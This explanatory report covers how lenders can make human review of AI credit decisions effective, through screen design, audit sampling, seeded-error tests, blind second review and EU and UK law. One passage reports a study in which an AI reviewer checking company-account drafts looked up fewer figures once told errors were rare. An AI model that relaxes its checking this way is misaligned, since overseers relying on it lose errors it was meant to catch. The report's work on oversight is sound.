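If a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, the threshold for approval is a 50% probability of repayment. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, the threshold is 90%. These thresholds only work if the scores are accurate probabilities.

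The same number is less obviously the right one for dividing the categories shown to a reviewer, who has also read the application. Raising the threshold changes the advice for applicants near it, but it also makes a "yes" more convincing to reviewers and a "no" less so. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the threshold above is close to the best one if small changes in it have little effect on when reviewers follow the advice, and if the cases in which they follow it are fairly typical of all cases. The proof doesn't require knowing which bias the reviewers have, as long as a higher score never makes them less willing to approve.

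### The experiment with loan specialists

In late 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years in lending. Each judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They saw details such as the loan amount, income, time in the current job and three credit scores. After ten practice cases, they made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct one. A decision was correct if they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not. Because both mistakes cost the same, the theory predicted a threshold of 50%.

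| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and exact AI score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The category based on a threshold of 50 beat every other condition. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with it, about 7% faster than with the exact score. Categories based on the other two thresholds did about as well as no AI, so a bank that picks its categories by habit may gain nothing. German banks' traffic lights are also categories, and this result is a reason to ask how their boundaries were set.

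Most of the improvement over the exact score came from fewer wrongful refusals, which fell from 15% to 12% of decisions. The improvement was largest for middle scores, between 34 and 66, where accuracy rose from 58% to 66%. In every condition, the specialists sometimes went against the software's assessment. None of the applicants with scores of 33 or below had repaid on time, yet specialists who saw the exact scores approved 13% of them.

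The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, more often than the specialists were in even the best condition. The experiment's main limitation as a guide to human oversight is that the specialists had no information that the software lacked, and their own reading of an application added nothing to its score. The best they could do was follow the software, and the category helped because it made them do so more often. With the severance couple, the same effect would do harm, because the reviewer knows something the software does not. Dreyfuss and Hoong were planning experiments in which people have private information.

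The advantage over the exact score was also somewhat fragile. Without the specialists recruited through Prolific, a general survey platform, it was still 4 percentage points but no longer statistically significant, because the sample was smaller. The researchers also cite a study by other economists in which categories did not help people check facts. When specialists could choose, 69 of the 149 wanted the exact score, 45 a category and 35 no AI.

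The experiment also tested whether order matters by showing specialists the AI's result before the application in a tenth of cases. This did not significantly change how often they approved loans or how likely they thought repayment was. But anchoring could still have occurred, because it would raise approvals when the AI's result was favourable and lower them when it was unfavourable, and the two effects could cancel out in these averages.

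### Explaining a credit decision

Banks often explain a recommendation to help people judge it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether explanations help people spot errors. The 8,860 participants were ordinary UK adults, not professional reviewers. Each imagined being the applicant in five credit applications and chose whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decisions. Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals.

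The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

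| Correct responses | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applications | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on a single factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

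People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged it less accurately. Showing them the exact rule was especially harmful. In one application, the algorithm refused someone earning £180,000 a year purely because of a past debt collection account. Adding the rule to the combined explanation cut the share who challenged the refusal from 71% to 59%.

Almost everyone caught the wrong data because they could check it. The explanation listed a debt collection account, and the applicant's profile showed none. The other two errors were flaws in the algorithm's reasoning, so people had to decide for themselves whether the applicant was a good risk. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasoning led people to ask whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense.

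Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results only compare explanations with each other. The experiment also used only one example of each error, and three of the five decisions were wrong, which would make participants more suspicious than a reviewer at a lender with a 1% error rate. A risk analyst might recognise a bad lending rule more easily than a consumer, but an analyst who sees the same rule every day may also be more used to it.

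### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation outside finance. In the study, 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to fictional people whose profiles were based on real criminal records. They worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was and against whom. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

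The charts did not make people more accurate overall, and accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI 57% of the time with the charts and 59% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its usability at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without them.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap in a participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Unbiased participants who were right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with those numbers of decisions. The unequal numbers could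 therefore explain the whole improvement. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem of this kind, but the study would be much more convincing with equal numbers of decisions.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation makes a recommendation easier to follow whether or not the recommendation is right, and people can mistake that ease for evidence that it is right. An explanation improves the reviewer's accuracy only if it looks different when the software is wrong. A list of the model's most important factors may look much the same either way.

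The explanation also has to save the reviewer work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that checking must seem more worthwhile than trusting the advice, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may ignore even a good explanation.

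In a loan review, the explanation "income stability lowered the score by 14 points" is nearly useless, because the reviewer cannot check it against anything in the file. "Monthly income: $48,000, from the application form" is much better, especially with a link to the payslip that shows $4,000, because the reviewer can then find the error in seconds. A drafted credit proposal could similarly list each assumption next to the document that supports it.

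An explanation can leave out facts even when every figure in it is correct, and links to the file do not reveal what is missing. This is another reason for the reviewer to read the file before seeing which facts the software used.

### A review screen for the illustrative lender

The illustrative lender could combine these findings in a four-stage screen for the 600 cases a day that it routes to reviewers. The four stages fit into the usual six minutes.

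| Stage | What the screen shows | What the reviewer does | Time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application, supporting documents, the customer's own comments and any figures that conflict | Reads the file | 4 minutes |
| 2 | An empty form | Records "approve", "refuse" or "ask the customer", the fact that mattered most and where it is in the file | 30 seconds |
| 3 | Whether the chance of repayment is above or below the lender's threshold, and up to three reasons linked to documents | Checks the reasons against the file | 1 minute |
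| 4 | Both answers side by side | Makes the final decision and records what settled it | 30 seconds |

The score, the recommendation and its reasons stay hidden until the reviewer has completed the form with a first answer, and the reviewer can't change that answer afterwards. If it matches the recommendation, the case closes after the second stage, which leaves more time for disagreements.

Suppose the severance couple apply, and their living costs and loan payments will be $3,000 a month. They need $30,000 for the ten months until the pension starts, and their bank statement shows a severance payment of $60,000. The reviewer records "approve" and cites the statement. The screen then shows "below 90%" with the reason "no current income". The reviewer can see that the reason is true but leaves out the severance pay, so they override the recommendation.

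In another case, the reviewer approves an application because the payslip looks fine. The screen again shows "below 90%", but this time the reason links to a second loan on page six of the bank statement, which the reviewer had missed. The reviewer finds that the applicant can't afford the payments and changes the answer to "refuse". The reviewer has to give a short reason in both cases, so overriding the software takes no more effort than deferring to it.

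The lender should test the category in the third stage against the exact score, because its reviewers sometimes know things that the software does not. It should also avoid shortening the first stage when the queue grows. In the larger experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who saw the recommendation first followed bad advice 41% of the time without a timer and 59% with one. A reviewer with one minute to read a file will be guessing at the second stage and have little reason to defend that guess at the fourth. On a busy day, the lender would do better to drop the least risky cases and keep the full six minutes for the rest.

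## Auditing samples of decisions and testing the reviewers

A lender with a good review screen still has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, and it can't learn this from a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of typical checklist items, such as confirming that reviewers know people tend to trust AI too much, or that the system has a stop button. A lender could satisfy both items while its reviewers missed every error. The paper's alternative is to test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, which takes much more expertise.

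An *audit* rechecks a sample of final decisions to estimate how many are wrong. A test with *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, estimates the share of errors that reviewers catch. The lender needs both measurements. Final decisions may be accurate only because the software is good, and even a high detection rate doesn't prevent errors in cases that no reviewer sees.

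### How many decisions to audit

Suppose auditors recheck *n* randomly chosen decisions and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, each one has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The lender wants a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely if the error rate were really *p*. Setting that chance at 5% gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

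*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Auditors need 299 cases with no errors to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more. At six minutes per case, the smaller audit takes about 30 hours, half of the illustrative lender's daily reviewing time, and the larger one takes the whole team five days. The lender can spread the work over a month, but the result will then be an average in which a bad week may go unnoticed.

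The formula works only if the auditors find no errors. At the illustrative lender, 72 of the day's 100 errors remain after routing and review, and reviewers introduce about six more, so about 0.78% of final decisions are wrong. That is below 1%, but a sample of 299 would contain no errors only about one time in ten. To allow for one error in the sample, the lender needs 473 cases to support the same claim. It has to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes false reassurance more likely.

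Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 70%, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.7%, and the number of clean cases needed rises from 299 to about 427. This correction assumes that auditors are equally likely to catch any error. However large the sample, an auditor who rereads a file that never mentioned the couple's severance pay will not find it. For at least a few cases, auditors need evidence that the reviewers did not have, which may mean phoning the customer. Because of the selective-outcome problem, they also can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but they can judge whether the refusal made sense on the facts.

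### Which decisions to audit

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. The result is easy to interpret, but a sample of 300 decisions at the illustrative lender would include only about 18 that a person had reviewed. A *stratified* sample solves this by drawing separately from each group.

Suppose auditors check 500 automatic decisions and 500 reviewed ones over a month. They find three errors in the first group (0.6%) and 15 in the second (3%). Automatic decisions make up 94% of all decisions, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.94 × 0.6% + 0.06 × 3%, or about 0.74%. Dividing the 18 errors by the 1,000 sampled cases would give 1.8%, more than twice the correct estimate.

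In a *risk-weighted* sample, auditors check decisions more often when a mistake would do more harm. If they check one in ten large loans and one in 100 small ones, each error they find represents about ten errors among large loans or about 100 among small ones. Auditors find expensive mistakes quickly this way, but their estimate of the overall error rate is unstable because a single error in a small loan adds about 100 to the estimated total.

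Whatever the method, the sample must include decisions the software made alone, since they contain 60 of the lender's 78 remaining errors. In the recession example, unreviewed errors rose from 60 to 160 a day while the reviewers' results stayed the same. An audit of automatic decisions would show their error rate rising from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

### Measuring the detection rate

To test its reviewers, the lender puts cases with known mistakes into the normal queue and counts how many they catch. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 70%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage. This result lets the lender rule out a very low or nearly perfect detection rate, but a test of this size could easily miss a fall from 75% to 65%.

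Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If fifty seeded errors are divided evenly among ten reviewers, each reviewer gets only five. If every reviewer had a true detection rate of 70%, about one in six would find all five errors, and another one in six would find two or fewer. These differences would be due to chance, so they would not justify praising the first group or retraining the second.

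The test also needs seeded cases that are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to every file gets a perfect score. With both kinds, the lender can tell whether a reviewer has become better at recognising errors or just more suspicious.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Many use *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake, since there could still be a real threat.

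*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of images. The researchers calculated the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers, took about 100 tests per person while the tests were still reasonably hard. Decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

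If the illustrative lender seeded errors at the airport's rate, a reviewer with 60 cases a day would get fewer than two tests a day. Reaching 100 tests would take almost three months, and reaching 214 about six. Loan reviewers might need more or fewer tests, because the number depends on how much their abilities vary and how hard the tests are.

The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with hidden prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did better with the fake images also did better in these covert tests, which is good evidence that the scores measure a real skill. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the hidden items, so a lender whose reviewers catch 90% of seeded errors should expect them to catch less than 90% of real errors.

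Average scores rose over the four years. By the end, many screeners were close to the maximum, and it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 at the start. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%.

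### Making seeded errors realistic

Airport screeners can sometimes recognise a test because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. About a third of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. People who learn to recognise these signs may start looking for them instead of for threats.

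Loan reviewers could spot a test in the same way if someone changed the income in a file but left a debt ratio calculated from the old one. The lender can avoid this by reusing real mistakes that its audits have found, with new names and dates. An experiment with rare targets suggests that the lender should also vary the type of mistake.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for rare targets and mixed in extra screens with known targets. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets without the extra screens and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not measurably increase. So seeding can improve detection as well as measure it. In another experiment, students looked for two different letters, but all the extra screens contained the same one. They got better at finding only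 that letter. If a lender seeds only wrong incomes, its reviewers may get better at checking incomes but still overlook a missing severance payment.

These experiments used far more tests than a lender would, so the benefit at a lender could be much smaller. In the experiment with two letters, students worked through one block of screens without tests and another in which a quarter of the screens were tests. At the airport, 2.9% of images were tests.

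Seeded errors can also test AI checkers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts about company accounts, and some drafts contained one planted wrong figure. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the researchers told the reviewing model that only 3% were, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. This result is a reason not to tell an AI checker that the first model is nearly always right, though the experiment covered only one reviewing model and does not apply directly to people.

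### Keeping tests away from customers

In April 2006, a test image shut down security checkpoints at Atlanta's airport for two hours. Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software normally displayed "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it did not. Staff searched the bags on the conveyor belt for a suspicious device that did not exist, and then the airport was evacuated. AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown* reports that the screener had pressed the button that should have identified the test, but it did not respond. Arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late.

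A lender that changed a live application to create a test could refuse a real customer by mistake. Copying a whole file and giving it an invented customer is safer. The systems that send letters, make payments and contact credit agencies then need a list of test cases they must not act on. Reviewers must not see the list, but someone on duty must be able to check it at once if a reviewer raises an alarm. The lender also has to remove the test cases from its business statistics and any data it uses to train software.

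### A second review without the first answer

Another way to find missed errors is to give the same case to two people. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In a *blind* second review, the second person does not know what the first decided.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether people become careless when they know someone else will check the same images. In a simulated mammography task, participants searched noisy images for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the letters, while blind pairs found 71%. The pairs also raised more false alarms, three per 320 images instead of 1.6. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find 64%, so knowing about the other check did not make these participants careless.

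In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted to be correct. They spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors did. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the task, the second inspectors did not find measurably fewer letters than the first. With only about 20 people in each role, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

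Evidence from hospitals is similar. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied mammograms from 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Blinding the second reader made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, but fewer women had to return. First readers, who decide before the second review, also called back fewer women where that review was blind, so part of the reduction probably came from differences between screening centres.

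A second reader still adds work and false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, second readers of 99,013 mammograms found 82 cancers in addition to the 616 that the first readers found. To find them, the hospitals called back another 612 women, 530 of whom did not have cancer.

The illustrative lender could have a second reviewer blindly review 60 of its 600 routed cases a day, which would take that person's whole day. Over time, comparing the two sets of reviews would also help the lender estimate how many errors both people miss. Someone else would first have to settle the disagreements, because some of the supposed errors will be false alarms. Suppose one reviewer then has 30 confirmed errors in a set of cases and the other has 28, including 21 of the same ones. The second reviewer found 21 of the first one's 30 errors, or 70%. If the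 second reviewer also found 70% of all the errors, the set contains 28 ÷ 0.7, or 40. Together they found 37, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Banks often have a second person approve a decision after seeing the first person's assessment, which can change what the first person reports. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers, whose pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, proposed better ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and lowered some of the ratings. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts that were hardest to check. Overall, the approval step did not make the ratings more informative.

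Most of these banks required approval for nearly all ratings or for almost none, so other differences between the banks may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that having a second person approve a rating is a poor substitute for having them assess the case independently.

### What a low override rate means

Many lenders already record how often reviewers override the software. The rate depends on three things: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the detection rate (*d*), and the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change (*f*). If reviewers override every error they catch:

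override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

At the illustrative lender, the software gets about 6.7% of routed cases wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of those errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, so they override about 5.6% of routed cases. If that rate fell to 2%, the software might have improved or the reviewers might have started rubber-stamping. The table shows both possibilities.

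| Illustrative result for 600 reviewed cases | Better software | Rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 14 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 11 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 79% | 25% |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 32 |

Seeded errors distinguish rubber-stamping from improved software because they directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. Auditing cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software can confirm the result. In 100 such cases, auditors would find about five errors if the reviewers were rubber-stamping, but usually one or none if the software had improved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements for this reason, and asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they override.

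*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. This is a good rule over a long enough period, but a single day without overrides can be weak evidence of poor reviewing. A reviewer who sees 60 random cases a day with a 1% error rate has a 55% chance of seeing no errors that day. For the lender's routed cases, the chance is only about 2%.

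The lender can also compare reviewers' first and final answers, since the review screen described earlier has them record their own answer before they see the recommendation. If a reviewer's first answers often differ from the software's but the final ones almost never do, the reviewer is probably deferring to the software. If even the first answers never differ, the reviewer may not be reading the files closely, or may have guessed what the software will recommend.

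It could also help to have reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking the AI's work, as Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests. A reviewer who feels 95% sure on average but is right in only 80% of audited cases is overconfident. The ratings are useful only for cases with a known answer, because people can also become more confident in a wrong answer, as the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues did.

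### Rotation, skeptics, outsiders and pay

Coney also proposes rotating AI reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes that others missed, and bringing in outside experts. Others want to change what reviewers are paid for. Researchers have tested rotation and pay changes with loan officers, but not with people whose main job is to check software. The skeptic and the outside experts are only recommendations so far.

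The best evidence on rotation comes from a bank in Argentina that usually moved loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that officers' risk ratings became less optimistic and much more accurate as the move approached. After accounting for other banks' ratings, companies with the best rating were as likely to default as those with the next best at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points less likely by the end of the third. Computer-generated ratings based on the companies' accounts and payment histories showed no such pattern.

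The officers had a reason to report bad news before they left. A downgrade hurt their careers, but two to four times as much if their successor revealed the problem. Rotation therefore made them more honest about borrowers they already knew well. Rotation may not help when a reviewer is bored or trusts the software too much, because the next reviewer may trust it just as much.

Rotation can also make reviews worse. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2021), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that when a loan depends on soft information, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad result, so both may make less effort. A reviewer who moves also takes away knowledge of local customers, which is often the reason human review is worthwhile.

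Rotating tasks within a day addresses fatigue instead. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time, so the limit is weak evidence for any particular schedule at a lender.

An appointed skeptic would at least have permission to disagree. However, the other reviewers might become less careful, as Cymek's second inspectors did when they thought a partner had already searched the image. The skeptic might also feel obliged to find something and raise more false alarms. A lender could run a simple test by comparing the whole team's results on seeded cases in weeks with and without a skeptic.

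Outside experts have not grown used to the system's output, which Coney thinks will help them notice errors that regular reviewers miss. For a similar reason, the Financial Stability Board suggests that the staff who design an AI system should not also monitor it. The outside audit at Coinbase found serious problems, but nobody compared the auditors with an equally thorough internal team. Outsiders also know less about the lender's customers.

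The evidence for pay incentives is stronger. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which loan officers who earned more for good loans, not just for making loans, screened applicants more carefully and made more profitable decisions. But at the Zhejiang lender, some losses shrank and others grew after defaults began to count for more in officers' evaluations. A bonus for correct answers also did not prevent the misplaced confidence that Recchia and colleagues found.

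Paying reviewers for accuracy also requires measuring it. A bonus based only on the errors they catch rewards false alarms, while one based on seeded cases encourages them to look for signs of a test. With fewer than two seeded errors per reviewer a day, an individual bonus would depend heavily on luck for the first several months. The lender could first stop paying for speed and make sure that a justified override never counts against a reviewer's output. It could then base a small bonus on the whole team's results, including missed errors and false alarms.

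## What law and supervisors require of human review

The law leaves a lender's managers most of the choices about how to audit, test and pay its reviewers. But European law determines when a decision counts as a person's and what customers can demand when software made it. American law concentrates on making lenders tell applicants why they were refused. Financial supervisors add guidance, much of it voluntary, on how firms should organise human review.

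### When a person's involvement counts

A bank can't avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions just by having an employee sign off on them. The EU's national data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines in 2017, revised in 2018, that a company can't avoid these rules by "fabricating human involvement" and that a review has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

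The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a working way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper adds that employers must give them enough time. It doesn't interpret the law, so meeting its conditions doesn't prove that a bank complies.

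The table combines these conditions with those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its AI Act and British law.

| Condition | Where it appears | How a lender could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Data protection guidelines, AI Act | Reviewers don't know whether the system learns from data or follows fixed rules |
| Information | Data protection guidelines, AI Act, EDPS | Reviewers see a red light but not the file behind it |
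| Time | EDPS | Reviewers have 21.6 seconds for each case |
| Authority to change the result | Data protection guidelines, AI Act, EDPS | Managers discourage overrides |
| A route of appeal | GDPR, British law | Customers can complain, but nobody is able to reopen the case |

Lenders can neglect the time condition most easily, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum time for a review.

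Reviewers can also have formal authority to override a system but little ability to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, software at Poland's public employment services sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the software, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. An inspector would have learned very little about these reviews from a job description that mentioned the power to override.

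Reviewers' intentions are even harder to regulate. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. So even a competent reviewer with plenty of time and full authority may leave a discriminatory refusal in place.

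As a precaution, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations, regardless of who formally makes the decision. The EU's highest court had already reached a similar conclusion about credit scores.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions.

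A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, can give their own view and can contest the decision. A lender relying on either therefore doesn't need a person to approve each loan beforehand, but it needs someone who can reconsider the result afterwards.

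Credit reference agencies were a harder case because they produce a score but do not grant the loan. In the case that reached the Court of Justice of the EU, a bank had refused a German woman a loan after Schufa gave it a poor score for her. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights in its calculation as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

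In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges wanted to close a gap in the woman's right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she could have asked the bank to explain it, but the bank would not have known how Schufa calculated the score. Schufa knew, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to tell her.

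The court did not say how often a bank has to follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on the score, so lenders have to guess in all but the clearest cases. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 applicants a poor score. If the bank refuses 970 of them, the score probably determines the outcome. If the bank's analysts examine the files and approve 400, the agency can argue much more convincingly that people are deciding.

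Agreement rates are also ambiguous, because a high rate can mean either that the software is good or that reviewers are rubber-stamping its output. To show that its reviewers really decide, a lender needs other evidence, such as the answers they recorded before seeing the score or their results on errors planted to test them.

For the couple with the severance pay, Article 22 itself matters more than the ruling, because the bank's own rules produced the red light. If the front-desk employee had no power to change it, the refusal was automated even though an employee delivered it. The couple could then explain the severance pay and ask for a person to reconsider the application.

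To contest a decision, customers need to understand it. In February 2025, the court considered an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the software had applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For the couple, that explanation might be "with a monthly income of €2,500, you would have been approved".

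In early 2026, it was unclear whether Article 22 would change. The European Commission had proposed allowing a company to use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. AK Europa objected that this would abandon the general ban. By March, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to the article, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the move.

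### The AI Act and automation bias

While Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision, the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use certain systems. Software counts as high-risk under the Act if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. The category covers only assessments of natural persons, so it also excludes software used to assess companies for loans.

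Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions. Under Article 26, a bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

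Awareness of automation bias does little to reduce it, and it did not protect the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues. A bank could show each reviewer a slide about automation bias and see no change in their detection rate. Article 14 will achieve more if companies treat it as a design requirement, because the order in which a screen shows the evidence and the recommendation can change what people do.

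The act requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Lenders can decide whether a second reviewer is worth the cost.

The AI Act may not cover some of the software described here. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and interviewees told the Humboldt researchers that German banks' traffic lights follow simple rules. The data protection regulation makes no such distinction, so a refusal that follows from a fixed rule can still be an automated decision under Article 22. The AI Act may also cover the model that calculates a credit score, even if it does not cover the rules that turn the score into a red light.

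The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an article by the law firm White & Case.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A system that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law, which makes compliance much easier to demonstrate. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The delay gave lenders more time to prepare, but they still had no official standard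 for human oversight to follow.

### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain kept the EU's rule on automated decisions after Brexit, then relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles. A company may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a guide by GLACIS, which sells AI compliance tools.

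The British safeguards resemble those in the EU. A company has to tell customers about the decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. But an EU lender must first show that an exception applies, which a British lender usually doesn't have to do. The British system therefore depends more on what happens after a customer objects.

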